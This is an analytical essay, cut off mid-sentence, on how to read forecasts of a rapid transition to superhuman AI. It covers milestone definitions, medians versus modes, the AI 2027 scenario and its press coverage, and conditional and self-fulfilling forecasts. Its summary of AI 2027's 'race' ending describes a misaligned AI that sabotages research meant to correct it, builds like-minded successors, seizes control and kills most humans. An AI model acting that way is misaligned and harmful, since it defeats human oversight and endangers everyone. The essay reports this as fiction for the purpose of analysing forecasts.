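# The Epistemic Status of Forecasts of a Rapid Transition to Superhuman AI

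## What is being forecast, and what kinds of claim are made

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, each improved system speeds up the next round of improvement, and AI quickly becomes far more capable than humans. Some forecasters think this could begin within a few years and publish dates and probabilities for it. To judge such a forecast, a reader needs to know which event it dates and how strong the claim is, but people who argue about AI in public are often careless about both.

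### From Good to the present

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used "singularity" to mean the point at which superhuman intelligence makes our existing models of the world useless. John von Neumann had already applied the word to accelerating technology. Vinge based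 his timing mostly on the steady growth of computer hardware. He admitted that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the previous thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

Other early forecasters also reasoned by comparing computer hardware with the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Around the turn of the century, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

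Good's argument gives a reason to think that machines could go on improving machines, but no reason why the improvements should come faster and faster. If each new idea is harder to find than the last, progress may slow down instead, and forecasters still argue over this. Good's 1965 argument started from a machine that beats people at everything. Present-day forecasters talk of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, and a system that is better than people at AI research would be enough to start it. This is why forecasters now date several milestones, beginning with computer programming.

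### The milestones

Much of the current vocabulary comes from the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*. The wording below for the automated coder follows *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), and the wording for the superhuman AI researcher follows *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The stricter tests in the right-hand column come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. In those tests, "research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

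| Milestone | Meaning | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | AI that a leading AI company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers if it had to choose | Alone in a present-day AI project, on 5% of the project's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI | Its research taste equals that of a staff in which every researcher is as skilled as the top one |
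| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task | In 95% of remote jobs, its lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the median professional |

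With an automated coder, people still have to decide what is worth trying. With a SAR, AI research no longer needs people, but the definition of a SAR doesn't require any skill in law or medicine.

The time between milestones must also be forecast, and that forecast is shaky. In the simulations behind the 2025 model, some runs go from SAR to superintelligence in months, while in others the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power is available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within three years, which leaves a 40% chance of a longer wait. A forecast date for the automated coder therefore isn't also a date for superintelligence.

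"Timelines" therefore means very little until someone names the milestone. In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, expected the automated coder around 2030 and the SAR around 2031, and a newspaper could have reported either year as his forecast. One commenter on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave an earlier date than Lifland's for the automated coder but a later one for TED-AI, so neither of them has shorter timelines overall.

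Changing the definition can move a forecast by far more than a year. A 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median forecast of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that the way a survey frames its question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. They don't think definitions explain all of the disagreement, because people with similar training who look at the same data still arrive at very different dates.

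The meanings of labels also change. *AI 2027* originally gave dates for a "superhuman coder", which had to match a project whose programmers were all as good as its best one, each working thirty times faster and in thirty copies. The forecasters later replaced this headline milestone with the automated coder, which is less demanding, so comparing the old dates with the new ones partly means comparing different systems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, applies the word "superintelligence" to both SAR and TED-AI, although neither meets the table's definition of superintelligence. He does carefully distinguish between timelines to the creation of a system, to its effects in the physical world, to the point after which human decisions no longer change the course of events, and to the death of everyone.

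### The statistical terms

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks it is a little more likely than not to rain this afternoon might have a credence of 60% that it will.

A distribution spreads credence over all the possible answers. For example, a customer waiting for a parcel might give 10% to Monday, 30% to Tuesday, 20% to Wednesday, 15% each to Thursday and Friday, and 10% to a later day or never. The mode is the most likely date, which is Tuesday. The median is the date by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. That is Wednesday, because the running total is 40% through Tuesday and 60% through Wednesday. An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Here it covers Tuesday to Friday, leaving a 10% chance that the parcel comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never.

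Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. One dry day is almost no evidence about her calibration, so judging it requires a long record.

Forecast distributions for AI milestones tend to be lopsided, because a milestone can't arrive before the forecast is made but could easily arrive decades later. Lifland's December 2025 forecast, apparently for the automated coder, had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. Quoting only the median would hide that the 10th percentile is five years before it and the 90th more than fifty years after.

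### Five kinds of claim

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an illustrative scenario, which describes one possible course of events in detail without claiming that it is likely in all its details. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, "is building the biggest datacenters the world has ever seen." One wrong detail doesn't refute such a scenario, but a steady drift away from it counts against it, as does the failure of a causal step on which the rest of the story depends. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made this sort of check and found quantitative progress running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75% on preliminary data. This is evidence against the scenario's speed but has little bearing on its order of events.

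A probability for a date is harder to refute. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's view amounted to "there is a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029", which is compatible with a SAR in 2028 and with none by 2040. An outcome counts against a stated probability only to the extent that a rival forecast gave that outcome a higher probability. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to a SAR by the end of 2027 and another gives 10%. If none arrives by then, the evidence favours the second forecaster by nine to one, because the first gave that result a 10% chance and the second gave it 90%. Had they said 60% and 45%, the same result would favour the second by 55 to 40, which is very weak evidence. Many disagreements between actual forecasters are closer to the 60% and 45% case, and settling them would take a long series of resolved questions.

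Some forecasts are conditional, meaning that they give a probability on the assumption that some stated condition holds. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect that a SAR will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Such a forecast can be tested only if the condition holds. If governments or companies deliberately slow development substantially, the forecast goes untested, however long a SAR takes to arrive. Prediction markets handle this problem by refunding everyone's money when the condition fails, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains. A forecaster has no such mechanism and has to define the condition precisely beforehand. Otherwise, people will disagree about whether a delay of a few months was "substantial".

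A forecast that gives a confident date is the easiest kind to refute, because one only has to wait. Vinge opened his essay with such a forecast: "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." The thirty years ended in 2023 without a superhuman machine, though a determined defender could argue that the "technological means" existed and nobody had yet put them together. His looser window, which runs to 2030, is still open. Good's forecast for the twentieth century also failed, but he had only called it more likely than not, so the failure counts against him less than it would against someone who had been certain. Headlines tend to make a forecast sound firmer than its text does. Lifland and colleagues, for example, titled their conditional forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", which is hedged but omits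 the condition.

Claims about outcomes concern what superhuman AI would do to us, and the early literature contains confident claims that it would save humanity and that it would end human dominance. Good began his paper with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Vinge predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". Good's claim would be refuted if humanity survived for centuries without an ultraintelligent machine, and Vinge's if people still ran their own affairs long after machines had overtaken them. Both tests come far too late to guide anyone, and if predictions of human extinction were right, nobody would survive to confirm them. Until then, the evidence is indirect and comes from how present systems behave and whether methods for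 controlling them keep working as the systems improve.

A forecaster can be very pessimistic without making a claim of this last kind. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a fast transition would probably kill everyone but might go well. He also lists reasons the transition might not happen so fast, including a decision to stop, mistaken estimates and unforeseen bottlenecks. Evidence could make each of these more or less likely.

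### Opinion in November 2026

The people who expect the earliest dates and the gravest dangers are a small, closely connected circle, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and most of them still think the extreme risks are years away, not months. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are among the earliest. In its update of 10 November, all the authors thought a SAR likely in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown, and they gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thought it a clear mistake to rule out superintelligence in 2027, but worried that some people had begun to treat it as the baseline. The technology writer Ramez Naam rejected the view of AI progress that both forecasts assume. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argued that data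 on real work inside OpenAI and Google show that AI is impressive but far less capable than the influential forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

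## What a named year does and does not claim

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, none of its authors thought it more likely than not that superhuman AI would exist by the end of 2027. Many people who heard of the scenario still took its title for a predicted date. The confusion came partly from the title and partly from the shape of the authors' probability distributions. When a distribution is lopsided, an event can be more likely to happen in one particular year than in any other, yet still probably not happen by the end of that year.

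### The story and how the authors wrote it

The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They improve, especially at writing code, and by early 2026 software research runs 1.5 times as fast as it would with people alone. In early 2027, when agents can do nearly all the coding, China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) of OpenBrain's best model. AI systems then speed up their own improvement and reach superintelligence in about a year. Staff at OpenBrain notice signs that their AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend. It seems to be sabotaging the research meant to correct those goals. Someone resigns and leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to vote on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind.

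The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and the misaligned AI builds successors that share its goals. By 2030 it effectively controls everything, and it kills almost all humans with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain takes a little time to switch to a safer method of building AI. The method works, although nobody has had time to confirm that it does, and people survive, perhaps with very few of them holding most of the power.

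Lifland gave this summary in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview where he also explained why the scenario has two endings. He and his co-authors wanted to work out what success might look like, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They also tried to write a good ending that didn't depend on luck, but couldn't make its geopolitics believable. The two endings therefore don't represent equal probabilities. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), Max Harms found only the race ending realistic and thought the slowdown ending was full of "wildly optimistic miracles".

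Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team's estimates of computing power went almost directly into the story. Their timing forecasts came later, so the year in the title didn't come out of a model. Those forecasts mainly explained reasoning the team had already used, because shifting the plot by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting.

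### Where the year came from

The named year came from Kokotajlo, the lead author. His median for AGI was 2027 in January 2024, when work on the first draft began, and still 2027 a year later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved it to 2028. Lifland's median was 2038 when the drafting began and 2031 when the scenario was published.

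The authors did not move the story to match. Alexander explained at the launch, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), that they kept the date because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a 20% chance of moving at least that quickly.

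The forecasts published alongside the story had medians later than 2027, even though they were for the superhuman coder, a milestone that comes well before superintelligence. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave medians of 2030 and 2028 respectively, and three professional forecasters together arrived at 2033. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050. All the model-based forecasts had 2027 among the most likely years. By April 2025, the year in the title was one author's former median, though it was still his mode and close to the mode of his co-authors.

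### The most likely year and the middle one

Even a short time estimate can be very lopsided. Lifland, for instance, gave a median of three months for AI to get from small software projects to very large ones, with an 80% interval from half a month to eighteen months. Progress six times faster than the median would shorten the time by two and a half months, while progress six times slower would lengthen it by fifteen.

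This estimate has a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The forecaster thinks it equally likely that the wait will be some factor shorter than the median or the same factor longer. Suppose that the median wait for a milestone is four years and that σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 1. Then:

- The mode is the median × e^(−σ²), which is 4 ÷ 2.72, or about 1.5 years.
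- The chance of arrival by the mode is Φ(−σ), which is 16%. (Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its middle.)
- The 90th percentile is the median × e^(1.28σ), or about 14 years.

In whole years, the same distribution looks like this:

| Year of arrival | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8% | 8% |
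| 2nd | 16% | 24% |
| 3rd | 14% | 39% |
| 4th | 11% | 50% |
| 5th | 9% | 59% |
| 6th to 10th | 23% | 82% |
| 11th to 20th | 13% | 95% |
| Later | 5% | 100% |

Someone who believes these numbers and has to name the most likely year must name the second. She also thinks there is a 76% chance that the second year will end without the milestone, so she has no reason to be surprised if it does.

Kokotajlo's own forecast had the same general shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution for the arrival of TED-AI. The mode was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything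 later. He imagines a policymaker hearing this and concluding that Kokotajlo has no idea when TED-AI will arrive. Ord thinks this conclusion undersells the forecast but is a much better summary than "4 years", which almost everyone would take to mean three to five.

Kokotajlo's distribution has a heavier tail than the one in the table. His 90th percentile was at least six times as far away as his median, compared with 3.6 times in the example, even though he also gave a higher chance of arrival by the mode. No single lognormal has both features. Lifland gives a reason to expect such a tail. Companies can't keep increasing their computing power and research staff at the present rate, so if AGI hasn't arrived by some time in the 2030s, progress towards it will probably be slower.

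Readers can't treat a list of medians as a timetable. In early 2026, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and TED-AI were about three years apart, yet his median for the wait between them was about 1.25 years. Both figures are correct, and they differ because adding one long-tailed distribution to another pushes the median of the total beyond the sum of the two medians.

### What detail costs and what it buys

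The year is only one of many specific claims in *AI 2027*. In the story, J. D. Vance wins the 2028 presidential election and the AI has one particular set of goals. Each claim lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. The probability that two things both happen is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so it can never exceed the probability of either one alone (the conjunction rule). If a story contains twenty claims, each with an 80% chance of being right given that the earlier ones were, the whole story has a chance of 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. A detailed story can seem more likely than a bare statement because it is easier to picture, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

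Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025), that the probability of exactly this scenario happening was "extremely small". He had no confidence that Vance would even run. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance that AI would have the goals it has in the story. The authors tried to depict what they thought most likely on the larger questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far governments would get involved.

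Lifland says vague claims are more likely to be true, but a specific claim, even an improbable one, gives people something to dispute and build on. "AI will change the economy" is almost certainly right, but nobody could plan anything with it. Working through the details can also turn up things the forecasters hadn't considered. In one war game run by Kokotajlo's team, players had their superhuman AI design a reliable lie detector. Two governments could then check a treaty by questioning each other's leaders every day, which made possible agreements that had looked hopeless. The president in the game also used the device to test people's loyalty, which led to a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo says his team hadn't been thinking about lie detectors until then.

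A story built from the most likely next step can end up unusually uneventful. Lifland supposes that each month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. An author who always picks the most likely outcome for the next month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over three years is about 67%. The authors tried to correct for this. Lifland suspects that they should have gone further, although any particular surprise would have given critics something improbable to criticize.

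Harms thinks the same habit makes the story too fast, and compares it to the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. For example, a project might have ten steps, each with a 70% chance of taking one month and a 30% chance of taking six. One month is the most likely duration for each step, so a step-by-step account finishes in ten months. But the chance that all ten steps take one month is under 3%. The most likely number of delayed steps is three, which makes the total 25 months.

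Harms is probably right about why the scenario in *AI 2027* has no major disruptions, such as a war or a sudden collapse in chip supplies. His argument explains the choice of year less well. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the drafting began, and the authors wrote the steps to fit it.

### Whether the title misled people

*AI 2027* got far more attention than its authors expected, around the 90th percentile of what Lifland had thought possible. Most of it was favourable, including some from people who disagreed with the forecast. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, rejected the timeline but thought the scenario had started a useful discussion. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called its narrative "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Much of the response was about the date, and Lifland accepts that the title contributed to this. Some readers were annoyed to find that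 2027 wasn't the authors' median.

Their annoyance is understandable, because most people will assume that someone who puts a year on an event expects it by then. The medians, which showed when the authors expected superhuman AI, were in a footnote and the supplements. In April 2025, Harms had already predicted that people would look back on the scenario as too fast, and he wished that the authors had warned of this more visibly than in places like the first footnote. Another critic, who writes as titotal, argued that the scenario created a dangerous illusion of certainty, given the errors he had found in the model behind its dates.

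AI 2027 acknowledged its uncertainty when it was published. Its foreword called the story "one of many possible futures", and the subtitle of Alexander's launch post was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". A few months later, Kokotajlo told Sun in an interview that some people took the authors to be more confident than they were, but that most didn't seem to make this mistake. In November 2025 the authors still added a note to the foreword "to prevent misunderstandings". They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been somewhat later.

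The note didn't prevent the next round. In December the group released a new forecasting model, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier models had. Newspapers reported that an expert had postponed the end of humanity. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of what the articles had got wrong:

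- *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027.
- Several papers compared the old mode with the new model's central estimate, or with Kokotajlo's new medians, and reported the whole difference as a change of mind.
- Several papers also gave Kokotajlo's name to dates that came from Lifland's settings, which the model's website displayed by default.

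The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* (2026) shows how the second mistake happens. The article correctly describes 2027 as the authors' "most likely" year and quotes Kokotajlo saying their timelines were already longer than that when the story was published. It then compares the story's date for superintelligence, 2027, with the new model's, 2034, a gap of seven years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, and his modal year had hardly moved.

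The forecasters accepted part of the blame for this. Comparing a mode with a median was wrong, they wrote, "but tricky since we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". That seems fair. The foreword makes clear that they were not sure of 2027, but a journalist could read everything on the front page and still compare the wrong pair of numbers.

The complaint that the story should have been set in a later year is weaker. In the table above, the milestone is less likely to arrive in the fourth year, the median, than in the second. A story set in the fourth year might also be less useful, since a one-in-five chance of losing control of the world within three years deserves a detailed look. A later date would, however, take longer to look wrong, and the milestone would be more likely to have arrived by then. On the same figures, it has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of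 the median year but only a 24% chance by the end of the modal year.

These points justify setting the story in 2027 better than they justify using the year as the title. Anyone who saw only the title learned the mode of a distribution without being told that it was a mode, and could not tell how much probability lay in later years. Lifland still sees some good in the result, because many people came to believe that superhuman AI could arrive soon, which was the authors' message. The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, also has a year in its title.

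### If 2027 passes quietly

Ord thinks most people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, though academics may hope they will read it as a median. He warns that when such a year passes without incident, the public may dismiss whoever named it, along with their wider community, and he expects some of this in 2027. This would matter most if advanced AI does take another decade, because people who work on its risks would still have time to do something useful but might have lost the credibility to do it. Kokotajlo also told Sun that "it's going to be a mess in 2027" because the scenario will have been partly right and partly wrong, and many people will focus on what was wrong.

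The higher the probability a forecaster gave to AGI by a certain year, the more it counts against them if that year ends without it. In early 2026 Kokotajlo put about 20% on AGI by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI, the result will favour a sceptic who gave 2% over him by 98 to 80, which is very weak evidence. If he had given 65%, it would favour the sceptic by 98 to 35, or nearly three to one.

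## Conditional forecasts and the attempt to change the outcome

If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), the forecasters may have been wrong about how fast AI research was moving, or governments and companies may have slowed it down, perhaps because of the forecasts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues published their conditional forecast of a SAR in 2027 and, in the same post, urged the industry to pause or slow down. The forecast and the appeal are consistent, just as a doctor can tell a patient that he will probably have a heart attack within ten years if he keeps smoking, and then try to get him to stop.

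### Two correct reports of one view

A SAR could arrive with or without a slowdown. Its overall probability is the average of the probabilities in those two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. This is the law of total probability (the upright bar means "given"):

P(SAR) = P(SAR | no slowdown) × P(no slowdown) + P(SAR | slowdown) × P(slowdown)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if there is no slowdown and a 10% chance if there is one. She thinks there is a 70% chance of no slowdown. Her overall probability is then (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 45%.

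She can truthfully tell one journalist that a SAR is likely in 2027 without a slowdown, and another that a SAR in 2027 is less likely than not. At even odds, she would bet on a SAR in 2027 if a slowdown cancelled the bet, because she puts the chance of a SAR without a slowdown at 60%. She would refuse the same bet if a slowdown did not cancel it.

If she campaigns for a slowdown, she is trying to lower the 70%. Raising the chance of a slowdown from 30% to 60% would reduce her overall probability of a SAR from 45% to 30%, even though she hadn't changed her mind about the technology. Someone who saw only the overall figures might think she had lost confidence in her forecast.

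Forecasters who give the same overall figure can also disagree in ways that matter for policy. Another forecaster might give 45% with or without a slowdown, because he thinks secret projects would carry on regardless. He agrees with her on the overall chance of a SAR in 2027 but thinks her campaign is a waste of time.

### If the condition fails

The obvious objection to conditional forecasts is that they go untested when their conditions fail. A forecaster could blame a slowdown every time a SAR failed to appear and never be proved wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways of being correct. A forecast is observationally correct, which is the only kind of correctness that can be checked against data, if it is right about every condition that can still occur once the forecast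 is published. It is counterfactually correct if it is also right about the conditions that can't.

The forecaster can mostly answer this by publishing all three of her numbers. Events will then test her 30% for a slowdown and either her 60% or her 10%, depending on whether the slowdown happens. If 2027 passes with no slowdown and no SAR, that favours a sceptic who gave 10% to an unslowed SAR over her by nine to four. She can also predict things that should happen before any slowdown, such as how much AI will be speeding up research by the spring. If those predictions fail, her 60% loses most of its support, even if a slowdown then prevents it from being tested directly. Engineers can say what weight would bring down a bridge without loading it until it collapses, and people believe them because their theory has worked elsewhere. Forecasters of AI have much less of a theory, so they have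 to rely more on early predictions.

Scoring can also give a forecaster a reason to influence the outcome. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster can't influence the event, she gets the best expected score by stating her real credence, and statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. But in the example she expects a score of 0.24 on her 60% forecast for the unslowed case and 0.09 on her 10% forecast for a slowdown, because an unlikely event is easier to predict than a toss-up. Her score will therefore probably be better if there is a slowdown. If governments listen to her, she could announce 95% for the unslowed case and frighten them into slowing development, and that forecast would never be scored because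 its condition wouldn't be met.

Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this way when forecasts influence events. One of their remedies pays the forecaster partly according to how well things turn out for whoever acts on the forecast. That might suit a consultant with one client, but it would be hard to arrange for a public warning, where readers must rely on the forecaster's reasons and her early predictions.

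### Deciding beforehand what a slowdown is

Suppose one company stops training new models for two months, its rivals carry on, and a SAR arrives in February 2028. The forecaster can claim that a slowdown spoiled her forecast, and a critic can reply that the industry as a whole never slowed down. Each has a motive to define "slowdown" in their own favor. The worst definition would be "any decision that keeps a SAR from arriving in 2027", which would make the forecast nearly impossible to refute. Some cases are also hard to classify. A chip shortage isn't deliberate, and a company that holds back a model because it misbehaves has acted deliberately, but perhaps only for a few weeks and for commercial reasons.

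The remedy is to write down a test that a stranger could apply. For example, a slowdown might mean that a law or signed agreement stops the three companies with the most computing power from training any model above a stated size for at least six months of 2027, with a named person to judge doubtful cases. Any such cutoff is arbitrary, since a pause of five months and three weeks wouldn't count. A forecaster who dislikes that can give separate probabilities for the outcome under no pause, a three-month pause and a year's pause. Climate scientists already work this way. Boeken and colleagues give the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose conditional forecasts project future temperatures under various scenarios of air pollution. The drawback of using several scenarios is that the forecaster has more numbers to defend and each condition is less likely to be met.

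### A probability given a policy is not the policy's effect

The forecaster in the example gives a SAR a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The fifty-point difference may not be the effect she would expect from imposing a slowdown, because the circumstances that lead people to slow down may also affect how soon a SAR would arrive.

Imagine 200 equally likely futures. In 100 of them, AI progress in early 2027 is alarmingly fast, and in the other 100 it is sluggish. Governments impose a slowdown in 80 of the alarming futures and in 20 of the sluggish ones. A slowdown halves the chance of a SAR that year, from 80% to 40% if progress is alarming and from 10% to 5% if it is sluggish.

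| | Alarming progress | Sluggish progress | All futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | SAR in 32 of 80 | SAR in 1 of 20 | SAR in 33 of 100 |
| No slowdown | SAR in 16 of 20 | SAR in 8 of 80 | SAR in 24 of 100 |

Slowdowns would halve the chance of a SAR, from 45% if none of the 200 futures had one to 22.5% if all of them did. Yet the probability of a SAR is 33% given a slowdown and 24% given none, which could be misread as showing that slowdowns speed up AI. The alarming progress confounds the comparison, because it makes both a slowdown and a SAR more likely. Confounding can also work the other way. If companies agreed to slow down mainly when their research had stalled and they had little to lose, the conditional probabilities would exaggerate how much the slowdown reduced the chance of a SAR.

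The economist Robin Hanson invented futarchy, a form of government in which traders bet on how things will go under each proposed policy, and the government adopts the policy with the best price. The blogger Dynomight objected, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, that such markets yield conditional probabilities, which are no better evidence of causation than any other correlation. A later post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, gives the example of vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels die less often, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. A market on whether a random person will die should therefore show a lower price for people with high levels, even if the vitamin does nothing. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if Hillary Clinton became president. If Kim Jong-un's hold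 on North Korea affected both her chances of election and the danger of an attack, the market prices would show a correlation between her presidency and an attack, even if her presidency did nothing to cause one.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, on his blog, Hanson concedes that decision-makers want to know what each choice would cause, while the markets estimate what will happen given each choice. But in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* he argues that the problem is manageable. A government could announce the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders needn't worry that the decision will depend on information they don't yet have. Or it could make some decisions at random and use the prices that apply to those. In the 200 futures, deciding by coin toss would bring the conditional figures back to 22.5% and 45%, because the toss is unrelated to how alarming AI progress is.

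Hanson may well be right that the flaw is minor when a company is choosing a chief executive, but it looks serious for an AI slowdown. No government will decide at random whether to halt the industry, and the officials who decide will probably have seen confidential evidence that the traders haven't. Alarming progress is also the most likely reason for a slowdown.

A forecaster can at least state which claim she is making. A forecast that begins "if there turns out to be no slowdown" describes a world where none happened, probably because AI had not scared anyone very much. "If nobody intervenes, however alarming things get" introduces a causal claim about what AI development would do without intervention. Forecasts that extend current trends are closer to the causal kind, since they leave intervention out. Estimating the effect of a slowdown requires a separate argument about mechanisms,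 such as how much research depends on large training runs and how much would continue in secret.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The previous sections assumed that forecasting an event doesn't change its probability. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) pointed out that in human affairs it can. Predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect its orbit. But in his parable of 1932, a rumour that a sound bank is insolvent leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Merton describes a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief that becomes true because of how people act on it. The prophet then cites the outcome as proof of having been right from the start. A footnote mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it doesn't come true.

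As Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that correct economic forecasts were generally impossible because people can react to a published forecast in ways that make it false. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster can allow for this reaction. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election polls that year.

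If P is the published prediction and R(P) is the outcome after people react to it, a correct public prediction is a fixed point, a value P* for which R(P*) = P*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, summarises an earlier result that a fixed point exists if R is continuous and bounded. When P is a probability, this is because the true chance can't be lower than an announced 0% or higher than an announced 100%. So if the true chance changes continuously as the announcement rises from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal somewhere along the way.

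The reaction to a forecast doesn't always change smoothly with the forecast. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In this example, there are always few cases with distancing and many without it. A forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases and a forecast of 50% or less leads to many, so no forecast can be correct. But the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the policymakers do.

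This is a further reason to prefer conditional forecasts of AI, but it holds only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through the condition. A prediction that a SAR is likely in 2027 without a slowdown might lead investors to put more money into AI companies. Announcing the 60% estimate would then change the probability being estimated, even if nobody slows down.

Even when a fixed point exists, the forecaster has to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that this requires knowing the whole reaction to the forecast, including how far people will believe it. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that in an economy with uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. So the 1954 result shows that a forecast can be correct even when it influences the outcome, which Morgenstern had doubted,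 but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will produce such a forecast.

### Working out a self-consistent forecast

Suppose that announcing a probability p of a SAR in 2027 makes the true chance 0.6 − 0.5p. Every ten points on the forecast then frighten people enough to take five points off the real chance. The forecast is correct only if

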